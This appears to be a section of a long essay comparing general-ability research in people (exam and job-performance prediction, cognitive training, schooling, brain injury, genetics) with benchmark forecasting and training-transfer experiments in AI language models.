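In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children who took a set of reasoning tests at age 11 and national exams in up to 25 subjects at 16. The general factor from the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the exams. If we pick two of these children at random, the one who scored higher on the general factor from the tests also scored higher on the one from the exams about 80% of the time.

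The general factor helped predict results in all 25 subjects, but not equally well. It accounted for 58.6% of the variance in maths, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. If two children are picked at random, the one with the higher general score gets the better maths result 78% of the time and the better art result 64% of the time.

The correlation of 0.81 is between two factors with measurement error removed, so it is higher than a school would find in its own records. If the test scores and the overall exam results each had a reliability of 0.9, the ordinary correlation between them would be about 0.73, which is still very strong for a forecast made five years ahead. The correlation doesn't show that ability caused the exam results, since a good primary school or a home full of books could have raised both the test scores and the exam results.

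### Job performance

The best-known estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance is 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Deary (2005), in *Intelligence, health and death*, relied on their review when he called intelligence tests "unrivalled as predictors of job performance", though he added that they don't account for most of the differences between people.

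Much of that 0.51 came from a statistical correction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired them for their test scores, restriction of range weakens the correlation, because the low scorers are missing. To undo this, researchers divide the standard deviation of the applicants' test scores by that of the employees' scores. If the result is U and the correlation among employees is r, the estimated correlation among applicants is

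Ur/√(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

Suppose a company hires the applicants who score in the top half on the test. The employees' scores then have only about 60% of the applicants' spread, so U, the ratio of the applicants' spread to the employees', is 1.67. Correcting for this difference raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

In many studies, however, the employer gave the test to current staff it had hired in some other way, such as by interview. Nobody knew how widely the original applicants' scores would have varied, so reviewers borrowed a value of U from other studies, often ones in which the test had decided who was hired. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that these borrowed values had inflated the estimates for decades.

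Suppose a company hires the half of its applicants who do best in an interview, and interview scores correlate at 0.5 with test scores. The spread of test scores among those hired is then about 92% of the spread among all applicants. Correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.25 only to 0.27. Even 0.5 is generous, since Sackett and colleagues found no higher correlation between ability tests and other common hiring methods. They recommended leaving such studies uncorrected unless there is good evidence about the applicants.

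*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares old and new estimates of how strongly hiring measures correlate with job performance. The estimate for general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had the highest new estimate, at 0.42.

The size of the cut is still in dispute. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the case for leaving studies of current staff uncorrected. The need for correction depends largely on how employers originally chose those staff. Some may have used an older ability test, or several hurdles that all favoured able people. If the original method correlated at 0.8 with the new test and the company hired the top 30%, U would be 1.37, which is substantial.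 Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think they are uncommon. Other critics object that the new average ignores job complexity, even though ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones.

Sackett and colleagues have the better case against borrowing a large correction from studies in which people were hired differently. But making no correction assumes that U is close to 1, which often can't be confirmed from the old studies either.

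The practical difference between correlations of 0.51 and 0.31 is smaller than one might expect from the argument. The person with the higher test score is the better worker in 67% of random pairs if the correlation is 0.51, and in 60% if it is 0.31. Even the lower correlation is useful to a large employer. If a company hires the top tenth of its applicants by test score, a correlation of 0.31 means that their average performance will be about half a standard deviation above the typical applicant's, compared with 0.9 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.51.

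### What specific abilities add for people

In 1994, Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout tested whether specific abilities, such as verbal, spatial or mechanical ability, improve predictions of job performance made from a general score. They studied US Air Force recruits in seven jobs, using the first principal component of the military's entrance tests as the general score and the other components as specific abilities. The general score was the best predictor of how well recruits performed samples of their work. Adding the specific components produced a statistically significant improvement, but one too small to matter much in practice.

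We should expect specific abilities to improve predictions only slightly over a general score, even if they are useful. Suppose a general score correlates with job performance at 0.5, and a specific ability, unrelated to the general score, correlates with job performance at 0.2. Using both gives a correlation of √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.54. The specific ability adds only 0.04, although ranking workers by that ability alone would put the better worker first in 56% of random pairs.

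Specific abilities may better predict what people will be good at than how well they will do overall. In 2007, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 people whose SAT scores by age 13 had put them in the top 1% for their age. More than 25 years after the test, those who had been relatively better at maths were more likely to have achieved something in science or technology, such as a patent, and those relatively better at verbal questions were more likely to have done so in the humanities. All of them had high general scores, so a general score could hardly have predicted which field they would succeed in.

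### Forecasting a benchmark from other benchmarks

AI developers have usually forecast performance from the amount of computation used in training. Within one family of models, errors tend to decrease in a straight line as computation rises, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. But each family has its own line on each benchmark, and a developer may have trained only three or four models in a family, which is too few to fit a line with much confidence.

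In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt to predict how language models perform on new tasks from a few general capability scores, taken from the principal components of ordinary benchmark results. They assume that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability, but that a given level of capability leads to the same performance on a new task in every family. This lets them use models from all the families to fit a single curve for the new task.

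Suppose a model with capability S succeeds on a difficult task at a rate of 1/(1 + e^(−(S − 4))). Models with capabilities of 1 and 2 succeed only 5% and 12% of the time, but the curve that fits their scores predicts that a model with a capability of 5 will succeed 73% of the time. Ruan and colleagues used this approach to forecast how well stronger models would do on agentic tasks, such as using software tools, from those models' scores on simpler benchmarks.

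Someone still has to run a few models on the new task before fitting a curve. The curve also predicts only a model's average score on the whole benchmark, not which questions the model will get right.

### Zhu's test on economic benchmarks

Zhu made a stricter comparison, using a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so the main results are based on those.

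Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare models' output on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at the command line, τ³-Banking covers multi-step banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests software tool use. A buyer might reasonably expect these "economic" benchmarks to measure something that science questions don't. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis.

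All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall was just short of the 15 points required to pass, and its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall.

The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis, which compares the results with random data, supported keeping only one factor, both before and after the date adjustment. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But a hard coding test (0.82) and a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers (0.69) did too, so calling the factor "economic" would be misleading.

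Zhu then predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other 11, testing on models not used to fit the predictor. In the results below, an R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than guessing the average.

| Information used | R² on economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.46 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.77 |
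| Three factors | 0.81 |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 0.80 |

The plain average predicts the economic benchmarks very well. With 11 benchmarks and a typical correlation of 0.79, the formula at the start of this section also gives 0.77, so the economic benchmarks are about as predictable as any other benchmark in the set would be. Some of this success comes from progress over time, since release date and size alone reach 0.46, but the average score removes nearly 60% of the error they leave.

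Three factors predicted performance slightly better than the average did. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, the average puts a random pair of models in the right order about 84% of the time, and three factors do so about 86% of the time. The improvement was statistically clear for the four benchmarks together and for each one separately except τ²-Bench.

The advantage appears with linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but reverses with tree-based methods, which split the models into groups according to whether a score is above or below a cut-off. The tree-based methods made larger errors in both cases, probably because they approximate a smooth trend with steps, and with fewer than 80 models to learn from, extra factors give them more chances to split on noise. The linear results are therefore more convincing, but a gain that disappears when the method changes isn't a strong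 argument for replacing the average.

Zhu also reports an R² of only 0.11 for the first factor alone, which seems to contradict the other results. It is probably this low because Zhu used one of three rotated factors, and rotation had divided the general dimension among them. The first principal component holds 79% of the total variance here, so a score based on a single general factor would be almost the same as the average and should predict about as well.

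### How one factor and several predictors can both be right

Zhu's structural test found one factor, yet several factors made better predictions. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. In this example, 12 tests form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.7 between the groups. The first component explains 77% of the variance, and the second has an eigenvalue of 0.8. In a sample the size of Zhu's, the second eigenvalue of random data can reach about 1.57, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor even though the tests form two groups.

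The overall average of 11 tests predicts the held-out twelfth with an R² of 0.72. Using a separate average for each group, so that the five tests most like the held-out one can count for more, raises R² to 0.77. The two groups are real, and using them improves the prediction a little, but they are too similar for the structural test to separate.

Zhu's actual numbers are similar, with a second eigenvalue of 0.91 and a gain in R² of about 0.04. The gain wasn't specific to paid work, since three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. So the scores have more than one dimension, but there is no evidence that one of them is economic ability.

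The test also doesn't show whether academic benchmarks alone can predict scores on work-like tasks, a question that matters to buyers. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Removing all four at once would have tested this.

### Predicting success task by task

Someone who wants to give a model a particular task needs a different kind of forecast. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which starts with the tasks rather than the models.

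The team wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A question about which conclusions follow from "all A are B" and similar premises might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for modelling minds. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

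GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. The team then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's 18 scores make up its profile.

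The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model to predict from the ratings which questions that model would get right. They measured accuracy as how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had failed. Guessing would score 0.50. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

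| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
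| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, predictors based on the ratings do no better than a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions. Once the ratings existed, though, Zhou and colleagues needed only four seconds on a laptop chip to train each predictor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The main advantage of the ratings is that they predict success better on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were also closer to the actual success rates, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

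Reasoning models were harder to predict. For GPT-4o, the prediction score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of correct forecasts.

The row for average scores understates how well a single number can predict performance. An average assigns the same chance of success to every question, so it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. A fairer comparison uses a single difficulty rating, which the researchers got by asking GPT-4o to rate how hard each question was from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that rating achieves 0.70, or four fifths of the full set's advantage over guessing. On new tasks, it achieves about two thirds of the full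 set's advantage.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from the ability profile without a trained predictor. Their formula subtracts each demand from the model's matching ability and converts the difference into a chance of success. A model with an ability of 4 has an 88% chance of meeting a demand of 2, and one with an ability of 2 has a 12% chance of meeting a demand of 4. The formula then averages these chances, giving extra weight to the lowest. It scored 0.76 on familiar tasks, only slightly more than the 0.73 for a single difficulty rating. Most of ADeLe's lead therefore comes from learning how each model responds to combinations of demands, and less from the ability profile shown on the chart.

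### Does factor analysis suit AI?

The ADeLe Team presents its method as a replacement for factor analysis, which it says needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, both of which AI research lacks. A skill that every model in a sample has, or that none of them has, produces no differences between models, so it can't appear as a factor. The structure of human abilities changes slowly, but new AI models arrive every few months, and a skill that nobody could measure last year may become the main difference between this year's models. Psychologists also spent decades building a diverse set of tests, while studies of AI mostly use whatever benchmarks are popular.

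Both points are right, and they are good reasons not to read a list of factors as a list of what AI can do. The team also blames these two problems for most of the disagreement over whether models have one, two or three factors. That is less convincing, because the studies also differed in their rules for keeping factors and their assumptions about whether factors may correlate.

The team also argues that a model with only one to three underlying capabilities can't be "jagged", meaning very good at some things and oddly bad at others. But a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance leaves 25% for such unevenness. Finding one factor means that the models in a sample differ mostly along one dimension, though each may still have hundreds of separate skills.

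A similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index is that its scale depends on which other models and benchmarks it includes. An ADeLe profile doesn't depend on other models, because it uses only the model's own results and fixed ratings of the questions. Both methods still depend on the choice of tests. For example, few of ADeLe's questions involve social reasoning, so its scores for that ability are shaky.

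ADeLe has not shown that there are 18 separate abilities either. The researchers chose the scales in advance, some of the demands correlate above 0.8, and six ratings predict almost as well as 19. The team says the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers check how well the scales predict.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* applies the profiles to newer models and reports almost steady progress along the scales. The analysis leaves out Claude. It also has no questions rated above level 5, so its estimates for the best models are less certain.

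### What one number buys and what a profile adds

For both people and AI models, a single score predicts well who will do better on the next test, and adding more dimensions helps little. Specific abilities barely improved the Air Force's predictions, and using three factors instead of one raised Zhu's R² by 0.04. A general score predicts about 77% of the variance in AI models' results on a new benchmark, compared with about 37% of the variance in people's results on a new part of the Wechsler test, though some of the difference comes from comparing AI models of different ages.

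A profile of separate scores is more useful than a single score for deciding what someone should do. It can help steer one gifted teenager towards engineering and another towards writing, or help a company decide which requests to send to a cheap model and which to a person. This is partly because these decisions require ranking tasks, whereas an employer with one vacancy needs to rank applicants.

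The AI studies haven't yet tested whether benchmark scores predict performance at work, the kind of prediction that caused so much trouble in psychology. They mostly use benchmarks to predict other benchmarks, which is like using one part of an intelligence test to predict another. Zhu leaves open whether even benchmarks that imitate professional work predict performance in it. Among people, the general factor accounted for 59% of the variance in maths exams, but a correlation of 0.31 with job performance corresponds to only about 10%. If benchmark scores are similarly weaker at predicting job performance, a model that ranks first by a few points may be no better at the job.

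## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

A general score can predict a child's exam results five years ahead even if a school can't learn from it how to improve them. Children with large vocabularies tend to reason well, but the correlation doesn't show whether vocabulary lessons would improve their reasoning. To find out, researchers have to change one ability and measure the others.

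Psychologists call a gain on untrained tasks "transfer". Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese.

If training raised general ability (g), scores on every test should rise in proportion to the test's loading on g. Suppose people practise a memory test with a loading of 0.7, and their scores rise by 0.8 standard deviations. If the whole gain came through g, then g rose by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 standard deviations. Scores on a reasoning test with a loading of 0.6 should then rise by 0.6 × 0.8/0.7, or about 0.69 standard deviations. If only the practised test improves, the gain must have come from something narrower, such as a trick for memorising digits.

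A lack of transfer wouldn't refute general ability, because practice could raise one score without changing the general ability behind it. Similarly, holding a match under one thermometer raises only that thermometer's reading, but temperature still explains why thermometers' readings correlate from place to place. Training experiments therefore mainly test whether practice can raise a general ability, and only indirectly test whether one exists.

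### Memory training and "brain" training

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a common exercise, people see a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item two places back, then three places back as they improve. Working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so psychologists hoped such exercises would make people more intelligent.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working memory training. Trained people gained about 0.8 standard deviations more than the control group on the practised tasks and very similar ones, about 0.3 more on other working memory tasks, and less than 0.1 more on tests of verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic. If the groups start out equal, a random trained person outscores a random untrained one 71% of the time on the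 practised tasks, 58% on other working memory tasks and at most 53% on the remaining tests.

Even small gains on distant tests may not come from the training. People who spend weeks on a brain-training course may expect to improve and try harder on the final tests. Researchers control for this by giving the comparison group, called an active control group, another demanding activity. Gobet and Sala combined results for working memory training, video games, music, chess and exergames (video games that involve physical exercise). The average gain on distant tests, known as far transfer, was 0.12 standard deviations across all the studies. It was 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

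Near transfer remained after the same corrections. The table shows gains in standard deviations. The figures for distant tests come from Gobet and Sala, and those for memory tasks come from *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019).

| People trained in working memory | Gain on other memory tasks | Gain on distant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.49 | 0.01 |
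| Children with learning disabilities | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Adults | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Older adults | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The estimate of 0.49 for typical children is probably too high. It comes from only 11 samples, and the correction for publication bias raised it from 0.43, although such corrections usually lower an estimate. Sala and colleagues' pooled analysis, which pulls extreme results towards the average, gives 0.35.

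Forty-eight researchers in the field have defended cognitive training in a joint article. Many of them think that programmes differ in their effects, in which case an average could obscure the ones that work. Gobet and Sala checked this and found that results varied between programmes no more than chance would explain. But the typical group had only about 20 people, so chance alone could produce large differences. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study needs around 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably. These small trials could therefore have missed a programme that works, but the pooled results give no reason to expect one.

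*Working memory training in healthy young adults* shows why control groups matter. People aged 18 to 40 spent six weeks doing memory exercises, speed exercises or no training. Several intelligence scores rose after the memory training, but they rose just as much in the other two groups, probably because everyone was taking the tests for a second time. The memory exercises didn't clearly improve performance even on other measures of working memory.

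Larger and longer studies have had similar results. *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport* describes a six-week online study in which 11,430 people practised reasoning, memory, planning and attention, and improved only at the tasks they had practised. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a 2025 trial with 103 healthy older adults, found the same pattern after three months with a commercial app. Results for people with mild cognitive impairment are too uncertain to add much. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates far transfer for this group at 0.23 from eight trials, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.81. Much of that estimate comes from one trial with an implausibly large gain of 1.97.

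The most encouraging results come from ACTIVE, a trial with more than 2,800 healthy people over 65. Three groups each attended ten group sessions on memory, reasoning or speed, and some participants had refresher sessions later. According to *Alzheimer’s disease prevention*, the training mostly helped with the abilities it targeted. But ten years later, all three trained groups had declined less in everyday activities than the untrained group, and the speed group had a lower rate of dementia. The untrained group had no alternative activity, so expectations may have affected how well people said they were coping. Expectations are less likely to explain the dementia result, but only speed training produced it, so the finding needs to be replicated.

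The lack of far transfer is a problem for process overlap theory, in which nearly every hard test depends on executive processes such as working memory. If training had improved those processes, reasoning scores should have risen too. Kovacs and Conway could reply that people had only learned strategies for the exercises, and adults' small gains on other memory tasks support that reply.

These results are easier to reconcile with mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulation with 16 abilities, anything that directly raises one ability raises each of the others by a sixth as much. The average corrected gain on other memory tasks is 0.19, so reasoning should improve by about 0.03. A trial would need more than 15,000 people per group to detect this reliably, and even the pooled trials can barely distinguish it from zero. The theory also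 describes growth over years, whereas most of these programmes lasted weeks. The trials therefore rule out the large benefits that companies advertise but leave room for the small ones that mutualism predicts.

### Schooling

Some memory-training experiments involve only 10 or 12 hours of practice. A year of school provides hundreds of hours of lessons in many subjects, so it has a better chance of changing something general.

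People who stay in school longer have higher test scores, partly because high scorers tend to stay in school. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines three kinds of study that try to separate cause from selection, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people.

| Comparison | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|
| People with equal childhood scores who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 IQ points |
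| People before and after a reform that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

One of the best tests comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between the 1950s and the early 1970s. The change came at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare young men who were similar except in where they had grown up. They found that each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 points to the men's test scores at military service.

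A gain of 5.2 points means that a random person with the extra year outscores a random person without it 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a gain of 1.2 points. The three estimates differ partly because the birthday studies tested children of about 10 who were still in school, while the other two kinds tested people whose average ages were 63 and 48. Another reason is that the birthday studies used more tests of reading, arithmetic and other subjects taught directly in school. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest, so the children were learning more than the answers to school-like questions.

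Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine whether schooling had raised g, because most of the studies reported separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had data that were better suited to the question. Their 1,091 participants lived mostly around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test in 1947, aged 11, and all took a set of ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, each of which adjusted for the score at 11:

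- Education raises g, which raises every test in proportion to its loading.
- Education raises g and also has direct effects on two of the tests.
- Education doesn't affect g but has direct effects on seven of the tests.

The third model fitted best. The data count against an effect through g only because the gains were not proportional to the tests' g loadings. If they had been, direct effects on all ten tests would have been indistinguishable from an effect through g. The largest effect was on remembering stories. There was no detectable effect on repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, or remembering a sequence of positions.

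This is moderate evidence that schooling improves several skills rather than one general ability. All three models fitted well, scoring 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966 on an index where 1 is perfect. On another measure, which penalises complexity, the third model did better than the first by 19 points and the second by 10, but its lead over the second fell to about 2 when the researchers adjusted for childhood ability in a different way. Fifty years of work and ageing may also have erased a general gain that was present at age 20. Improvement on seven of the ten tests is also "general" in the sense of being broad, even if schooling didn't produce it by raising g.

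Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used age differences in schooling among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Schooling raised the children's working memory as well as their knowledge and their reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The three tests that showed no effect among the 70-year-olds all measure working memory, so schooling's benefit to working memory may fade. We would expect gains in all three abilities if schooling raised g, but also if lessons improved each ability separately.

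Studies that adjust for childhood scores have a further problem, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* examines for higher education. A single test measures childhood ability with some error, so adjusting for it removes only part of the original difference, and the rest looks like an effect of education. In the Edinburgh sample, scores at 11 correlated at 0.42 with years of education, which had a standard deviation of 1.13 years. If the childhood test had a reliability of 0.9, people's relative ability never changed, and education had no effect, the usual adjustment would still show a gain of about 0.7 IQ points per year of education, over half of the 1.2 points in the first row of the table. The reforms and birthday cut-offs avoid this problem, so they are the main reason to believe that schooling raises scores.

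### Brain injury

A brain injury lowers a test score by damaging something the person was using, whereas practice can raise a score just by teaching a trick. Injuries that destroy one skill and spare another led Gardner to propose separate intelligences. But we can't tell from individual patients how common such cases are, or whether injuries also tend to lower all scores together.

In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. The patients took up to 23 tests at least three months after their injuries. The researchers fitted two models to the scores. The first had correlated factors for abilities such as language, memory, visuospatial skill and speed. The second added a general factor and removed its influence from the other factors. The second model fitted better, with 0.948 on an index similar to the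 one above, compared with 0.912 for the first.

They then mapped which injuries were associated with low scores on each factor, adjusting for the amount of damage. Before they removed the general factor, the maps for different abilities overlapped considerably. Afterwards the maps were more distinct, and some abilities had clear locations of their own for the first time. Low scores on the general factor were associated with damage around the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and with damage to the fibres that connect distant regions.

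These results fit the idea that mental tasks share some components better than the idea that they all draw on one resource or share nothing. Breaking a connection that many tasks use would lower many scores, while a small injury elsewhere might only affect memory for words. If g were a supply of energy spread evenly through the brain, the location of an injury should matter much less than its size. If every skill had its own machinery, a general factor in the patients' scores would be harder to explain. However, the patients also differed in ability before they were injured, and those differences would produce a general factor anyway.

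The location of g is less certain than it appears on the maps. About half of the tests involve listening to, reading or producing words and numbers, so a general factor based on them may be weighted towards language, which in most people depends mainly on the left side of the brain. The second model also forces its factors to be uncorrelated, which alone should make their maps less alike.

### Genetic differences

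Genes differ between people from conception, before any practice or schooling, so they provide another source of variation to study. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) estimated the genetic correlation (the overlap in genetic influences) between each pair of seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679.

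All 21 genetic correlations were positive, from 0.14 to 0.87. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but the share differed enormously between tests:

| Test | Genetic variance shared through the factor |
|---|---|
| Joining numbers and letters in alternating order | 95% |
| Planning moves in a puzzle with hoops and pegs | 73% |
| Matching symbols to digits at speed | 69% |
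| Completing patterns | 68% |
| Verbal and numerical reasoning | 51% |
| Remembering the positions of pairs of cards | 42% |
| Reaction time | 9% |

These percentages describe only the genetic part of the differences between people, so a figure of 95% doesn't mean that genes account for 95% of the differences in test scores.

The average genetic correlation was 0.53, well below the figure close to 1 that Dalliard quotes against Thomson's theory and mutualism. But the result still counts against the simplest versions of those theories, in which the genetic correlations should match the ordinary ones, which averaged only 0.23 here. Errors in these short tests would weaken the ordinary correlations, but even if every test had a reliability of 0.65, the figure for the reasoning test, Spearman's correction would raise 0.23 only to 0.36. So the genetic influences on different abilities overlap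 more than the abilities themselves do, but they are far from identical.

The team also found 30 individual places in the genome associated with the general factor, but three of them affected the tests too unevenly to be acting through it. One of the three was in the gene APOE, which influences the risk of Alzheimer's disease. It was not related to verbal and numerical reasoning, which changes little with age in these data, but it was related to the other tests roughly in proportion to how well they reflect the general factor. A gene that affects how the brain ages can therefore look almost like a gene for general ability.

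Genetic predictions in a separate Scottish sample also showed both shared and specific influences. Adding a genetic score for the reasoning test to one for the general factor increased the explained variance in vocabulary by 62%. For a test of matching symbols to digits, adding the genetic score for a nearly identical test increased the explained variance by less than 1%.

Shared genes don't have to work through one mental ability. A variant could affect cells throughout the brain, improve one ability that then helps the others grow, or keep someone in school longer. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their results can't determine what causes the positive manifold. All their participants had European ancestry and lived in Britain, so the percentages may differ in other populations.

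### Pretraining language models

AI researchers can run cleaner experiments than psychologists because they can train two copies of the same model and change only one thing. The broadest change they can make is to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens (pieces of words). Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. On exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

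One change to pretraining thus raised most scores together, and the better model was the smaller one, so size alone isn't the general factor. But the model could have improved at each subject separately rather than in one general ability, because a larger collection of text contains more law, biology and history. To test this, researchers could remove everything about one subject from the text and add more of everything else. If scores in the missing subject rose with the rest, that would support Burnham's "deep" world of one underlying ability, while flat scores would support his "contingent" world of separate skills.

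Experiments with computer code come close to this test. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained models with and without code in the pretraining text. Including code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a model that had scored 50% on reasoning would score at most about 54%. Programming performance rose twelvefold. Learning to program evidently helps a little with other kinds of reasoning, which suggests that programming and other reasoning share some components, but most of the benefit is to programming.

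### Training a model only on mathematics

After pretraining, developers train models further on particular skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and training rewarded correct answers. Another learned by imitating solutions that a larger model had written. The table shows the percentage scores before and after this training.

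| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
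| Recognising made-up content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became far better at maths. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on all eight other tests, while the copy trained by imitation got worse on six. So the maths gain alone doesn't determine what happens to other skills. This is hard to reconcile with a strictly deep world, where all skills should rise together.

The planning result exaggerates the transfer. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points under both methods, probably because the original model, which had not been trained to answer questions, often failed to give its answer in the required form. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing each gain by the starting score, so planning counts as a 511% gain for reinforcement learning and outweighs the other tests. The average gain on the other seven tests is about 8 percentage points, compared with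 26 on the four maths tests. Some of those 8 points may also come from better formatting, and the instruction-following score rose by less than one point.

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity and choice of words, both of which reinforcement learning changed less than imitation did. The words whose probability reinforcement learning changed most included "But" and "So", which connect steps in an argument, whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problems. One plausible interpretation is that reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to work through problems in steps, which is also useful in science and programming. That tendency would be a shared component, broader than a maths skill but narrower than g.

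In a survey of more than 20 other open models, those trained by reinforcement learning also mostly kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some. The surveyed models also differed in size, design and training data, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence that the training method matters.

Transfer also depends on which skills a model has already encountered in training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports on reinforcement learning in six domains with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models readily improved at maths, programming and science when trained on other domains. Those three subjects are common in the models' pretraining text, so the new training may have drawn out skills that were already there. Training only on difficult problems improved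 results within a domain but reduced transfer to others.

Both experiments date from mid-2025 and used models much smaller than today's best, so the amounts of transfer may have changed since.

### Correlated skills that improve separately

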